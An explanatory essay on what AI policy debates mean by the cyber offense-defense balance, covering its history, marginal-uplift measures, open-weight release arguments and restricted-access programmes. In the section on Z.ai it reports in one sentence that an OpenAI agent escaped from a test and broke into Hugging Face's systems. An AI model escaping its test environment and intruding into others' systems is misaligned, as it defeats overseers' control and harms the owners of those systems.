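# What AI policy arguments mean by the balance between cyber attack and defence

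## Several meanings of one phrase

The offense-defense balance is a concept from the study of war. Loosely, it describes how hard or costly it is to attack successfully compared with defending. Political scientists developed it in the 1970s to explain why some periods are more dangerous than others. Scholars of cyber conflict later borrowed it, and it is now common in policy arguments about AI and computer security, usually as a claim that AI "favours attackers" or "favours defenders".

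Policies depend on claims about the balance between attack and defence. People who support the open release of AI models argue that a release adds little to what attackers already have. People who support restricted access want defenders to have a head start in using a new capability before attackers have an equivalent without safeguards. Supporters of defensive acceleration, the strategy of speeding up protective technologies rather than slowing technology as a whole, care most about which side ends up with the advantage in the long run. People who write security rules for power grids and water systems worry about rare attacks that cause enormous losses. Because these groups measure different things when they talk about the balance, two people can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about which side it favours.

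### Flaws, fixes and models

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone compromise a computer system. Larger and more complex systems have more flaws, so large programs tend to contain many that nobody has noticed. An exploit is a working method of abusing a vulnerability. Finding a flaw and building an exploit for it are separate jobs, and AI can speed up both.

A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. Until one exists, security specialists call the flaw a zero-day. A patch protects users only once they install it, and attackers can study a published patch to learn what it repairs. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible to the public and its installation on users' machines. A home computer that updates itself overnight has a short gap, but a hospital scanner that staff can't switch off may have a very long one.

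An AI model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that its developer adjusts during training and that determine how the model behaves. The developer of an open-weight model publishes this file, so anyone can download, run and modify the model, and nobody can recall the file once people have copied it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a current example, Beam, which has about 500 billion parameters. A closed model stays on its developer's computers and customers can use it only through the developer's service, so the developer can watch for misuse, block accounts, or reserve some functions for organisations it has vetted.

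Attackers and defenders want much the same help from AI, so access to it can benefit both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, gives the standard example. An AI system that helps an attacker discover vulnerabilities quickly can also help a defender find and patch them first. The report also points out that attackers with a capable open-weight model can work entirely offline, where no developer sees them.

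### From conquest to computers

The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of the balance between offense and defense in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The dilemma is that steps one state takes to protect itself tend to make other states less secure, even when nobody wants a war. How severe the dilemma is depends partly on whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, and partly on whether offense or defense has the advantage. For Jervis, the offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own.

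He then split the balance into two questions. The first is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar that its rival spends on forces that could attack, which bears on arms races. The second is whether, given the forces that both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb the other side's attack, which bears on whether a crisis turns into a war. European leaders before 1914 believed that whoever moved first would win quickly, which pushed them towards moving first. Trenches and machine guns then gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. So from the beginning the phrase covered both a spending ratio and an incentive to strike, and people could badly misjudge either.

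Twenty years later, critics still complained that the theory had no agreed definition of its central variable and no way to measure it. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) proposed dividing the cost of the forces an attacker would need to take the territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed to hold it. If a defender has deployed forces worth $10 billion and an attacker would need $30 billion worth to win, the ratio is three, and a higher ratio means a stronger defence. This ratio is an operationalization, a measurable quantity chosen to stand for a concept. It works well when the attacker wants land and the defender's army can be counted. It is harder to apply to a criminal gang that breaks into a payroll system, because the gang isn't trying to take land or win a decisive battle, and the defence depends partly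 on whether a software company in another country fixes its product soon.

Even scholars of conventional war used these terms in different senses. Van Evera, writing in the same year, used "offense dominant" to mean that conquest is easier than usual, though perhaps still harder than defence, because conquest is almost never easier than defence. In this sense, an era can be offense dominant even if every defender has the advantage. Readers of the claim "AI makes cyberspace offense dominant" therefore need to know whether it means that attackers now win or only that they do better than before.

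The historian of technology Rebecca Slayton has made the most careful attempt to apply the concept to computers. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), she argued that any measure has to include the value of an operation as well as its cost. In her *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), she explained that writers on cyber conflict had been using at least three different notions of the balance: the relative cost of attack and defence, the payoff per unit of effort, and the advantage of moving first. Her own definition compares the value of an attack to the attacker, minus its cost, with the value of defence to the defender, minus its cost. A defender who spends five dollars for every dollar the attacker spends seems to be losing on a cost ratio, but if what they are protecting is worth fifty times the defence budget, defending it is still worthwhile.

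Her definition also applies only to a particular pair of opponents, because costs depend on how skilfully each side manages complicated technology and how complicated its goal is, not on cyberspace in general. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), a policy brief drawn from the article, describes a race in which one side looks for randomly scattered flaws to exploit and the other looks for the same flaws to patch. If there are enough flaws, the defender is unlikely to patch them all in time. But defenders can check software for common errors before release, and they can scan and update their systems continually. They also have complete access to those systems, while the attacker has only a few ways in. In her view, much of what seems to be a natural advantage for attackers comes from poor management by defenders and the simpler goals that attackers usually pursue.

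Her test case was Stuxnet, the US-Israeli computer worm that attacked Iranian uranium enrichment. It probably cost the attackers hundreds of millions of dollars and the defenders only tens of millions, and it delayed Iran's programme by less than three months. Both sides seem to have valued that programme at around $10 billion a year, so it is unlikely that either was thinking mainly about cost.

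Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objected that Stuxnet is probably an outlier, and that enough breaches are public for researchers to build proper databases instead of relying on single cases. Slayton replied that people study the Cuban missile crisis because it was influential, not because it was typical. That is fair, though it doesn't make Stuxnet a guide to ordinary crime. She was more convincing on data. Many victims keep breaches quiet, and successful intruders rarely reveal the failed attempts that added to their costs. When she asked an organiser of a US National Security Agency exercise how many attempts a successful intrusion took, the organiser said nobody kept count because doing so would have distracted the intruders. Her own study of Stuxnet took a great deal of work, years after the event, and produced only order-of-magnitude estimates. Her definition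 is probably the best available, but hardly anyone can measure the quantities it requires. Policy debates therefore use quantities that someone can estimate, such as the number of attacks or the length of the patch gap, each of which captures part of what she meant.

### One phrase, many outcomes

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists the many outcomes that people have in mind when they use the phrase. The original one is stability, because both sides have less reason to attack if a technology helps defence more than offence. Others look at spending, and treat it as a sign of offensive advantage when defenders spend more than attackers. This is weak evidence, since published estimates of the cost of offensive operations differ by a factor of a million.

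The balance can also be measured by damage, but the result depends on who is measuring. Cyberattacks have caused substantial financial losses, while their military effects have been modest, as their limited role in Russia's invasion of Ukraine suggests. Another possible measure is coercion. A small state that can threaten a rich state's many digital targets gains influence from the threat, and may gain it even while the number of actual attacks falls. Lohn's last measure is inconvenience. An offensive advantage burdens people even when nobody attacks, because they have to remember thirty passwords or work in a building cut off from the internet.

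These outcomes can move in opposite directions. Suppose a hospital disconnects its laboratory machines from the internet. Damage from attacks goes down, spending and inconvenience go up, and a foreign government loses a target it could have threatened. The balance has shifted towards defence if it is measured by damage or coercion, but towards attack if it is measured by spending or inconvenience, and no further fact about the hospital would settle which way it has shifted overall.

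Lohn then asked what AI would change. The starting material was nine arguments from the literature for an offensive advantage in cyber conflict, nine for a defensive one, and 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict that Healey, Jervis and Nandrajog had gathered separately. Lohn considered how each would hold up at several levels of AI progress, from the systems of the time to ones that overcome what look like hard limits, and listed 44 expected effects. Some help defenders, such as rewriting insecure code and producing patches faster. Others hurt defenders, because AI will leave more software to protect and, if it replaces manual controls, operators may lose the ability to run a plant by hand after an attack. Several effects could help either side, because AI may write more or less secure code and may increase or reduce the weaknesses that many systems share.

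It would be a mistake to tally the 44 entries as a score for attack or defence, because they are unweighted, they concern different attackers and victims, and Lohn calls the individual assessments preliminary. Lohn also thinks a single definition of the balance is probably neither feasible nor desirable. It is more useful to ask how AI changes the current situation and how policy could push that change towards defence.

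However, policy affects the balance earlier than that. Bengio and colleagues observe that how the balance develops depends partly on choices about access to models, research funding and deployment standards. In one of their examples, operators in critical sectors, where reliability is essential, struggle to adopt AI security tools because there is no standard way to check that the tools work, while attackers face no such obstacle. A government that paid for a testing standard would change the balance in those sectors without changing any AI models.

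Every forecast of the balance therefore assumes some policy. Someone who predicts that AI will eventually favour defenders is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that somebody will pay for the patches and that hospitals will install them, so the prediction can't be a reason to stop paying. Likewise, if an analyst predicts a surge in attacks on the assumption that nobody restricts anything, the prediction is no evidence about what restrictions would do. In its summary of the same analysis, CSET, Lohn's research centre, rightly makes the forecast conditional. It says that defenders can gain more from AI than attackers if AI reliably performs their overwhelming routine tasks and if they keep up with faster discovery of flaws, but that this is far from guaranteed.

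### Four choices behind any measure

Quantifying the balance requires at least four choices, which most public statements about it leave unstated.

A shift in the balance can be measured against a baseline, the situation without the release or policy in question. Comparing with the past isn't enough, because attacks might have gone up anyway. Marginal uplift is the extra harm that attackers can do because of one model or release, compared with that baseline. Reflection AI uses the phrase in this sense when it judges Beam's cyber risk by whether the model materially shifts the offense-defense balance relative to comparable open-weight models. A model could cause no material shift by this measure even if all the available models together had made attackers far stronger. Baselines are also hard to observe. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether AI has raised the overall scale and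 severity of attacks, since a rise in recorded incidents could also come from better detection.

The balance depends on the period being measured. Attackers can use a new tool on the day they get it, while defenders often have to test, buy, install and train first, so the balance in the early months may be quite different from the balance ten years later. The long-run equilibrium is the level at which successful attacks settle once both sides have adopted the technology and adjusted. Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* gives theoretical reasons to expect a reversal before then. In its simple models, growing investment by both sides favours attackers at low levels of investment and defenders at high ones. Measuring only the first year would miss such a reversal, and measuring only the equilibrium would omit the harm done before it is reached.

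The balance also depends on whose attack and defence are being compared. Slayton considered a pair of opponents. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, consider society as a whole, because the effects of releasing an advanced model are global and reach far beyond particular adversaries. That suits a decision about release, which a developer makes once for everybody, but an overall measure can hide who is worse off. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls and national AI capability, describes under-resourced organisations on old systems that face stronger attackers but cannot absorb AI defences, and extends the point to whole countries. In the same year, the balance may favour defence for a bank with a round-the-clock security team and attack for a rural clinic with one part-time technician.

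The remaining choice is between the average case and the worst case. Most attacks cause losses that the victim survives. Tail risk is the chance of rare events, such as a long regional blackout, whose losses are so large that they can outweigh those of all ordinary incidents. According to Slayton's work on physical sabotage, attacks on machinery are expensive because they require knowledge of the physical process that no computer holds. That expense ought to keep them rare, but her policy brief warns that a determined adversary may be willing to pay it. Such an attack would barely change a count of incidents but could account for most of the total losses.

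### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Before the release of a certain open-weight model, a country suffers 100 successful ordinary attacks a year, each costing $1 million, and faces a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophic attack costing $50 billion. In the first year after the release, there are 130 ordinary attacks, and the chance of a catastrophe stays at 0.1%. Without the release there would have been 125 ordinary attacks that year, because attackers have other models to choose from. By the fifth year, defenders have adopted the technology too and ordinary attacks have dropped to 60, but the yearly chance of a catastrophe has risen to 0.3%.

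Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A 0.1% chance each year of losing $50 billion therefore counts as $50 million a year.

| | Before the release | Year one, without it | Year one, with it | Year five, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacks | 100 | 125 | 130 | 60 |
| Loss from ordinary attacks | $100 million | $125 million | $130 million | $60 million |
| Yearly chance of the catastrophe | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
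| Expected loss from the catastrophe | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million | $150 million |
| Total expected loss | $150 million | $175 million | $180 million | $210 million |

The release looks nearly harmless when judged by marginal uplift. It adds five attacks to the 125 that would have happened anyway, a 4% increase, at a cost of $5 million. A developer defending the decision to publish would quote this figure, which is correct.

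An official who has to staff the national emergency response instead compares this year's 130 attacks with last year's 100. By this measure the transition is harmful, and the 30 extra victims need help whichever model the attackers used. But the increase is a weak argument against this particular release, because 25 of the 30 extra attacks would have happened without it. It is a much better argument for preparing defenders early, or for a policy that covers all comparable models at once.

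In the long run, attacks fall 40%, from the original 100 a year to 60, so on this measure the technology has favoured defenders. How soon one can say so depends on how the number changes over time. If it falls in a straight line from 130 in year one to 60 in year five, the country suffers 415 attacks in the first four years, compared with 400 at the old rate. After the fifth year, the totals are 475 and 500. Evaluations of the total after four years and after five would therefore give opposite results.

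Including the possible catastrophe reverses the conclusion again. A 0.3% chance of losing $50 billion adds an expected loss of $150 million a year, which brings the total for year five to $210 million, against $150 million before the release. The chance of catastrophe tripled, but any increase to above 0.18% would have been enough to outweigh the benefit of having 40 fewer ordinary attacks. Yet in 997 out of 1,000 such years, no catastrophe occurs, the country loses $60 million, and the incident statistics look excellent. Using expected loss also involves a value judgement, because it treats one $50 billion disaster as exactly as bad as 50,000 separate attacks costing $1 million each. Many people would think the disaster worse, since it could overwhelm the insurers and repair crews that cope with ordinary attacks.

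The table covers the country as a whole, so it doesn't show who suffers the attacks. We can add another invented detail, in which large companies and small public bodies, such as schools and clinics, suffer 50 ordinary attacks each before the release. In year five, the companies suffer five and the public bodies 55. The total is still 60, but the companies now suffer a tenth as many attacks as before, while the public bodies suffer 10% more.

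The table also has no column for year five without the release, and without those figures nobody can say what effect the release had by then. If the other available models would have led to the same 60 attacks and the same 0.3% chance of a catastrophic attack, the release made no difference in year five. If defenders needed this model in particular to reduce attacks to 60, the release caused that reduction. It also added up to $100 million a year in expected loss if the people behind the catastrophic attack needed this model to carry it out.

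## The case for open release: what a model adds

In July 2026 some of the largest technology companies signed an open letter defending open-weight models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* names Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and the model-sharing site Hugging Face among the signers, and *Responsibility follows control*, a blog post by a supporter, counts more than 230 signers in total.

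Supporters of open release argue first that people who download a model can keep it, change it and run it without anyone's permission, while customers of a closed model depend on a company that can alter the terms or retire the product. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that this control lets a hospital run the model on its own machines without sending patient records to a supplier, and lets researchers repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. They add that an economy that uses many modified models is less likely to fail all at once than one that depends on a single model. Supporters also point to lower AI costs across industry, as the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, did on 2 December 2026 when it urged US lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers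 to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

Supporters of open release know that criminals will download the models too, but argue that criminals will get such models whatever the law does, so everyone else should have them for protection. The case therefore depends on marginal uplift, which is how much a model adds to what attackers can already do. Publishing a model that is excellent at hacking does little harm if attackers already have something as good, but a much weaker model could do a lot of harm if they have nothing like it.

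The other camp mostly accepts that some releases are harmless. Anthropic didn't sign the letter, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and asked for mandatory safety testing of sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The two camps disagree about how much added risk justifies stopping a release, and whether stopping it would reduce the risk at all.

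### Measuring the difference

Kapoor and colleagues gave the measure its standard form in February 2024. The 25 authors included academics, people from civil society groups, and staff of companies that publish open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. They called the quantity marginal risk:

*marginal uplift = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it*

Expected harm means the same as expected loss. Some readers took "marginal" to mean "small" rather than "compared with the alternatives", and the authors corrected them in a reply on the newsletter AI as Normal Technology.

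The framework has six steps. The paper works through them for one cyber threat, the automated search for software flaws.

1. Name the threat, and say who would carry it out and with what resources. Here the attackers range from a lone hacker to a state. The paper leaves out the writing of malicious software, which needs its own analysis, and complains that researchers often lump the two together.
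2. Estimate the existing risk without open models. Attackers had used automated tools to find flaws for years, some of them free. They also need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Organisations layer their protections so that one flaw doesn't expose everything, they scan their own software, and they pay outsiders who report flaws.
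4. Look for evidence of added risk. The authors knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search with an open model. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for it, but it was unclear whether these ran on open models.
5. Judge how easily defenders can respond to whatever is new. Language models were already extending the reach of a popular flaw-finding tool, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
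6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Steps 2 and 3 estimate the harm that would occur without the release, and steps 4 and 5 show how the release would change it. Six of the seven published misuse studies that the authors checked had skipped part of this work. The gaps didn't make those six studies wrong, but none of them could show on its own that open models had increased the risk.

The paper concluded that the current marginal risk was low for finding software flaws. But applying the same six-step framework to fake sexual images of real people showed a considerable marginal risk and no good defence.

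The paper's conclusion about cyber risk was reasonable at the time but is weaker evidence now. It relied partly on the absence of known cases, in a field where victims and attackers both keep quiet. It also relied on the assumptions listed under step 6: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that the offense-defense balance would not change dramatically as models improved. Citing the paper today to show that AI hasn't changed the balance therefore treats one of its assumptions as a finding.

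The authors also said that their framework cannot be used to decide whether to publish a model. It provides no way to weigh benefits against risks, and it misses dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

### From NTIA's report to the 2026 exemption

The US government adopted the same measure later in 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, reported to the president on open weights. Meta, Microsoft and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had recommended it in their comments. In the report's *Background* chapter, a risk counts as marginal only if it is greater for open models than for closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines, and greater than the risk from weights already in circulation.

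That definition is demanding because an open model's help to attackers doesn't count, however large, if a closed model helps them equally. NTIA used the definition to avoid stricter rules for open models than for alternatives with similar risks and benefits. It also saw how people might abuse the definition, and added that it isn't wise to distribute an unsafe system just because equally unsafe ones are already on the market.

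NTIA was less confident about cyberattacks than Kapoor and colleagues. Its *Public Safety* chapter called the marginal risk unclear and said it probably varied with the type of attack and with what the attacker could already do. The agency expected the largest near-term uplift in phishing and other ways of deceiving people. It also noted that researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so they may learn that a release was dangerous only when nobody can undo it. As a partial remedy, NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* suggested watching the best closed models, since open ones tend to match them within months or years. NTIA's final recommendation was that the government should not restrict open weights "at this time", but should collect evidence and keep the option of restricting some of them later.

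Federal policy has since changed. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government access certain models in the 30 days before release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). On 4 August officials showed companies the review framework. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the reviews are voluntary and cover only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. Open-weight models from US companies are exempt, although Xinhua's sources said that an open model might face review later if its abilities advanced sharply. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, noted that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Washington has not banned Chinese open models either. In October Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese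 Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, described limits on government purchasing and support for domestic competitors instead.

The outcome resembles NTIA's, since American developers may still publish weights freely. But NTIA wanted officials to keep measuring, and an exemption for a whole category requires no measurement. The exemption also removes the review before release, which is the only time a bad result could still stop the weights from being published.

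### Saxe on attackers who already have the tools

On 1 July 2026, a month before the exemption, the security researcher Joshua Saxe published one of the fullest security arguments for openness, *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026). Saxe argues that because both sides can use the same models, the balance depends on who adopts them faster and how. Defenders far outnumber attackers and own far more of the chips that run AI. They also control the software under attack and can check it before release. In Saxe's view, defenders have more to gain from AI, because a skilled, well-funded team of attackers can already break into any organisation it chooses, as paid test break-ins show.

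Saxe adds that for several years attackers have had AI that writes convincing lies, but they have not transformed their operations with it. They also have open models only a few months behind the closed ones. They can strip out the safety training and train these models further for attack, which makes them more useful to attackers than a closed model whose developer monitors its use.

Control over the software is a real advantage, because a company can repair a flaw before any attacker sees the product. The number of defenders is a weaker argument, since most of them are also targets, and a thousand extra clinics do not make any one clinic safer. The point about skilled teams shows that a model adds little for them, but leaves open how much it adds for people who could not have broken in before. As NTIA warned, the answer depends on prior ability. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source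 model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described researchers' worry that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was making advanced hacking much cheaper. The model rivalled leading American models as an agent at roughly half the running cost. A release can therefore add harm without adding new abilities if it lets more people afford existing ones.

Saxe concedes that stronger American open models would give attackers more capability "in the shadows", but argues that reliance on Chinese models is a greater danger. American laboratories have been giving up the open-weight market, so he asks readers to imagine 80% of AI use in liberal democracies running on models indirectly controlled by the Chinese government, with those models executing commands on everyone's servers. He compares this to a world in which China controls Windows and nobody else can inspect it.

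A joint report of 20 November 2026 from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) supports part of the premise. It found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, that much of this use is hard to track, and that the United States has no open alternative that competes on price and performance. The chairmen compared the situation to Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap network equipment spread through small and rural carriers before the government paid to remove it. Their first recommendation is to build an American alternative. Hedlin (2026) had urged the same in September in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

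Saxe presents this as a trade-off between supply-chain safety and help for attackers, but the trade-off may be milder than he suggests. An American model that only matched the best Chinese open model would give attackers almost nothing new, and it could still replace the Chinese one on American servers. The committee says that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance drive adoption, which suggests that matching the Chinese model at a good price might be enough to get the American one adopted. The choice becomes hard only if an American laboratory publishes a model much more capable than every existing open model.

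### Z.ai and the small security team

Z.ai argues that open release is fairer to defenders. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said that developers of open-source software and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools, instead of a few closed providers controlling them. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, describe the announcement as a challenge to Anthropic's Mythos 5. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5, which is a version of Anthropic's Fable 5 model without the cybersecurity safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* quotes Z.ai's slogan that an open world must also have "an open shield". Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, and reported that its models had already found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity.

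The scanning programme is useful, but it doesn't need open weights. Z.ai could run a closed model and send the maintainers its findings. A better example is Hugging Face's investigation of a break-in in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and got into the site's systems. The safeguards on leading American models blocked the work, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2. A security team in the middle of an incident has to analyse real attack material, and a cautious closed model may refuse to help. Hugging Face could have avoided this problem by being vetted earlier, but a supplier cannot vet every small organisation before it needs help.

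Criminals have the same freedom that helped Hugging Face. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. It acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights after release. The weights are now public, and the model's Hugging Face page has shown about 410,000 downloads in a month.

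### Added to what?

How much a model adds depends heavily on what it is compared with, and GLM-5.3 is an example. The scores below come from Z.ai's tests. CyberGym measures whether a model can find a flaw and confirm that it is real, and ExploitBench measures how far it gets in turning flaws into working attacks.

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| GLM-5.2, Z.ai's previous open model | 77.2% | 24.4% |
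| Kimi K3, a leading open rival | 80.0% | 32.2% |
| Mythos 5, closed and restricted | 83.8% | 78.0% |

Compared with a search engine, nearly everything GLM-5.3 does for an unskilled attacker is an addition, because a search engine can provide explanations of an attack but cannot do the work. GLM-5.3's exploitation score is more than double GLM-5.2's, but only 22 points above Kimi K3's, and its score for finding flaws is less than five points above Kimi K3's. It adds no exploitation ability over Mythos 5. None of these differences is an uplift in the full sense, because test scores don't count attacks, but they already support opposite verdicts on the same release, depending on the baseline.

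A model's uplift should be measured against what attackers can actually use, which excludes Mythos 5 for anyone Anthropic hasn't vetted. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article that favours open models, cites a joint evaluation of Kimi K3 by the US and British AI safety institutes in July. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most severe outcome, in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models with their safeguards off did so on 20 tasks on average. The article infers that the alarm may exceed the threat. The closed models' score has little bearing on that, since ordinary attackers can't switch the safeguards off. Kimi K3's failure is relevant, because a model that can't do something gives attackers no help with it, whatever else they can use. But that result is only about Kimi K3, and GLM-5.3 scored far higher on exploitation a month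 later.

Closed models that the public can use are harder to use as a baseline, because their effect depends on how well the developer monitors them. Suppose that unrestricted use of some capability would cause $100 million of harm a year, and that monitoring prevents 80% of it. Harm without an open release is then $20 million, and publishing an equally capable model adds $80 million. If monitoring prevents only 10%, publishing adds $10 million. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that monitoring works well, since a request to find flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or the program's owner. But De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, pointed out that usage limits, access controls and monitoring all stop working once people run the model themselves, and that attacks become hard to trace back to it.

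Saxe expects attackers to avoid closed models because dedicated teams would catch them, which is a good reason to offer closed models widely. But the better those teams are, the more an open model of equal ability adds to what attackers can do, unless something similar is already public. His case for open release therefore relies heavily on his claim that attackers already have good open models.

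### Five small steps

Even with the right baseline, judging one release at a time can mislead. If developers publish five models in succession, and each raises expected harm by 5% over its level just before, harm rises from 100 to 105, 110.3, 115.8, 121.6 and finally 127.6. The total increase is about 28%, although no single release added more than 5%. A rule that allowed any release adding less than 10% would pass all five. It would also pass ten more like them, and harm would then be more than double its starting level.

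The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first edition of the report by Bengio and colleagues, warned of this, saying that small marginal risks could add up until an unacceptably dangerous technology is released. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to the choice of baseline, which developers often leave unstated. A pre-AI baseline is fixed, for instance at the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available and so rises with every release. The paper found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent in saying which they used. Reflection AI's comparison of Beam with similar open-weight models uses a post-AI baseline.

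In the example, the fifth developer adds 5% by the moving baseline and 28% by the fixed one. The moving figure is the right measure of that developer's decision, since holding back the fifth model would only have kept harm at 121.6. The fixed figure measures how much worse off the public is than before the series began. A developer can honestly report the 5%, but a government that sees only such reports will not learn that harm has risen by 28% in total.

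One reply from supporters of open release is that restraint by a single developer achieves little when others will publish anyway. This is often true for a small developer, but it supports a common rule as much as it supports release. *Marginal Risk is BS*, a critique aimed at frontier developers in general, calls this reasoning anti-cooperative. It adds that there are only three to ten such developers, so on a naive estimate one developer's share of the risk is only three to ten times smaller than the total. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes how standards can erode when companies judge themselves against each other. This can happen gradually, through increases in risk too small to notice, or suddenly, when one company drops its safeguards and many others follow.

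A better reply is that defences accumulate too, because each release also gives defenders a new tool. The fifth step of the framework already requires an estimate of how defenders will respond. If they offset three of every five percentage points, five releases raise harm by about 10% instead of 28%. If they offset more than five points, harm falls with each release. Saxe's argument supports this reply, and anyone could test it by measuring whether defenders keep up.

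Astral Codex Ten, which is neutral on open weights, gives a political reply. It expects harm from hacking to grow gradually, so that the first serious incidents will cause alarm and governments will act long before the internet collapses. The post admits that this means accepting some very expensive hacks. But a late ban cannot undo the earlier releases. If the government acts after the fifth model, all five remain in circulation, and harm stays near 128 until defences improve.

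Sources disagree about how much a ban imposed after a model's release could achieve. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that most people need a hosting site to get the weights, or a cloud company to run a large model, and that US law can reach both. The *International AI Safety Report* says that a well-motivated actor could still obtain a copy. Both are probably right, so a ban would probably deter casual offenders much more than organised gangs or foreign states.

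Two recent proposals would change the test for release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), from November, keeps the comparison but sets the level of scrutiny by a model's distance from the closed frontier. Open models that exceed the frontier get the heaviest checks, and those well below it get light ones. This is practical, but it lets the accumulation continue, because a model that would have needed heavy checks one year needs only light ones the next if closed models have improved. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would instead tie the degree of openness to a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. A fixed safety standard would stop the accumulation, but it could also block a model when anyone can already download an equally capable one, which would deprive defenders of a tool while barely hindering attackers.

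## The case for restricted access: a head start

The case for open release is weakest when a developer has built a model that attackers can't yet match. Supporters of restricted access argue that in that situation the developer should let defenders use the model first. They care most about how long that head start lasts.

Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in a common operating system. If its developer releases it publicly, criminals and the company that makes the operating system can start searching for flaws the same day. But the company must also check each finding, write a fix, test it and get millions of customers to install it. If the company gets the model four months before criminals do, it will have done much of that work by the time they start. The argument therefore requires only a delay, though critics sometimes assume it requires keeping the model from attackers permanently.

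Restriction is also easier to undo than release, because a developer can widen access at any time. That is a good reason to begin with a small group when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is.

The head start has to be long enough for defenders to use, and they have to use it. Writers in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, compare restricted access to a quarantine that gives defenders a head start, and warn that it achieves nothing if defenders squander it. They want something like Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use, to get AI tools to defenders at scale. *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, from the think tank IAPS, calls the strategy differential access and warns that malicious use may otherwise spread faster than defensive use.

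### Glasswing, Daybreak and the defender's window

Anthropic announced the best-known scheme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely, so the company did not plan to make the model generally available.

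Anthropic instead gave access to 11 large partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Starting with software makers is sensible because one repair at Microsoft can protect customers who don't have access to Mythos themselves. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic reported that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws rather than how fast they could find them. In June it invited about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

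OpenAI built a similar system in parallel. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), which OpenAI published nine days after the Glasswing announcement, set out the principle that defenders should get advanced capabilities broadly, but that access should scale with trust. The company's Daybreak programme has two levels. Daybreak Blue supports common defensive work with OpenAI's mainline models, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive work. When OpenAI published *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) in September, it had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces. It also committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which it wanted defenders to use within six months, with priority for water systems, electric grids, local governments, small banks and others with little money for security.

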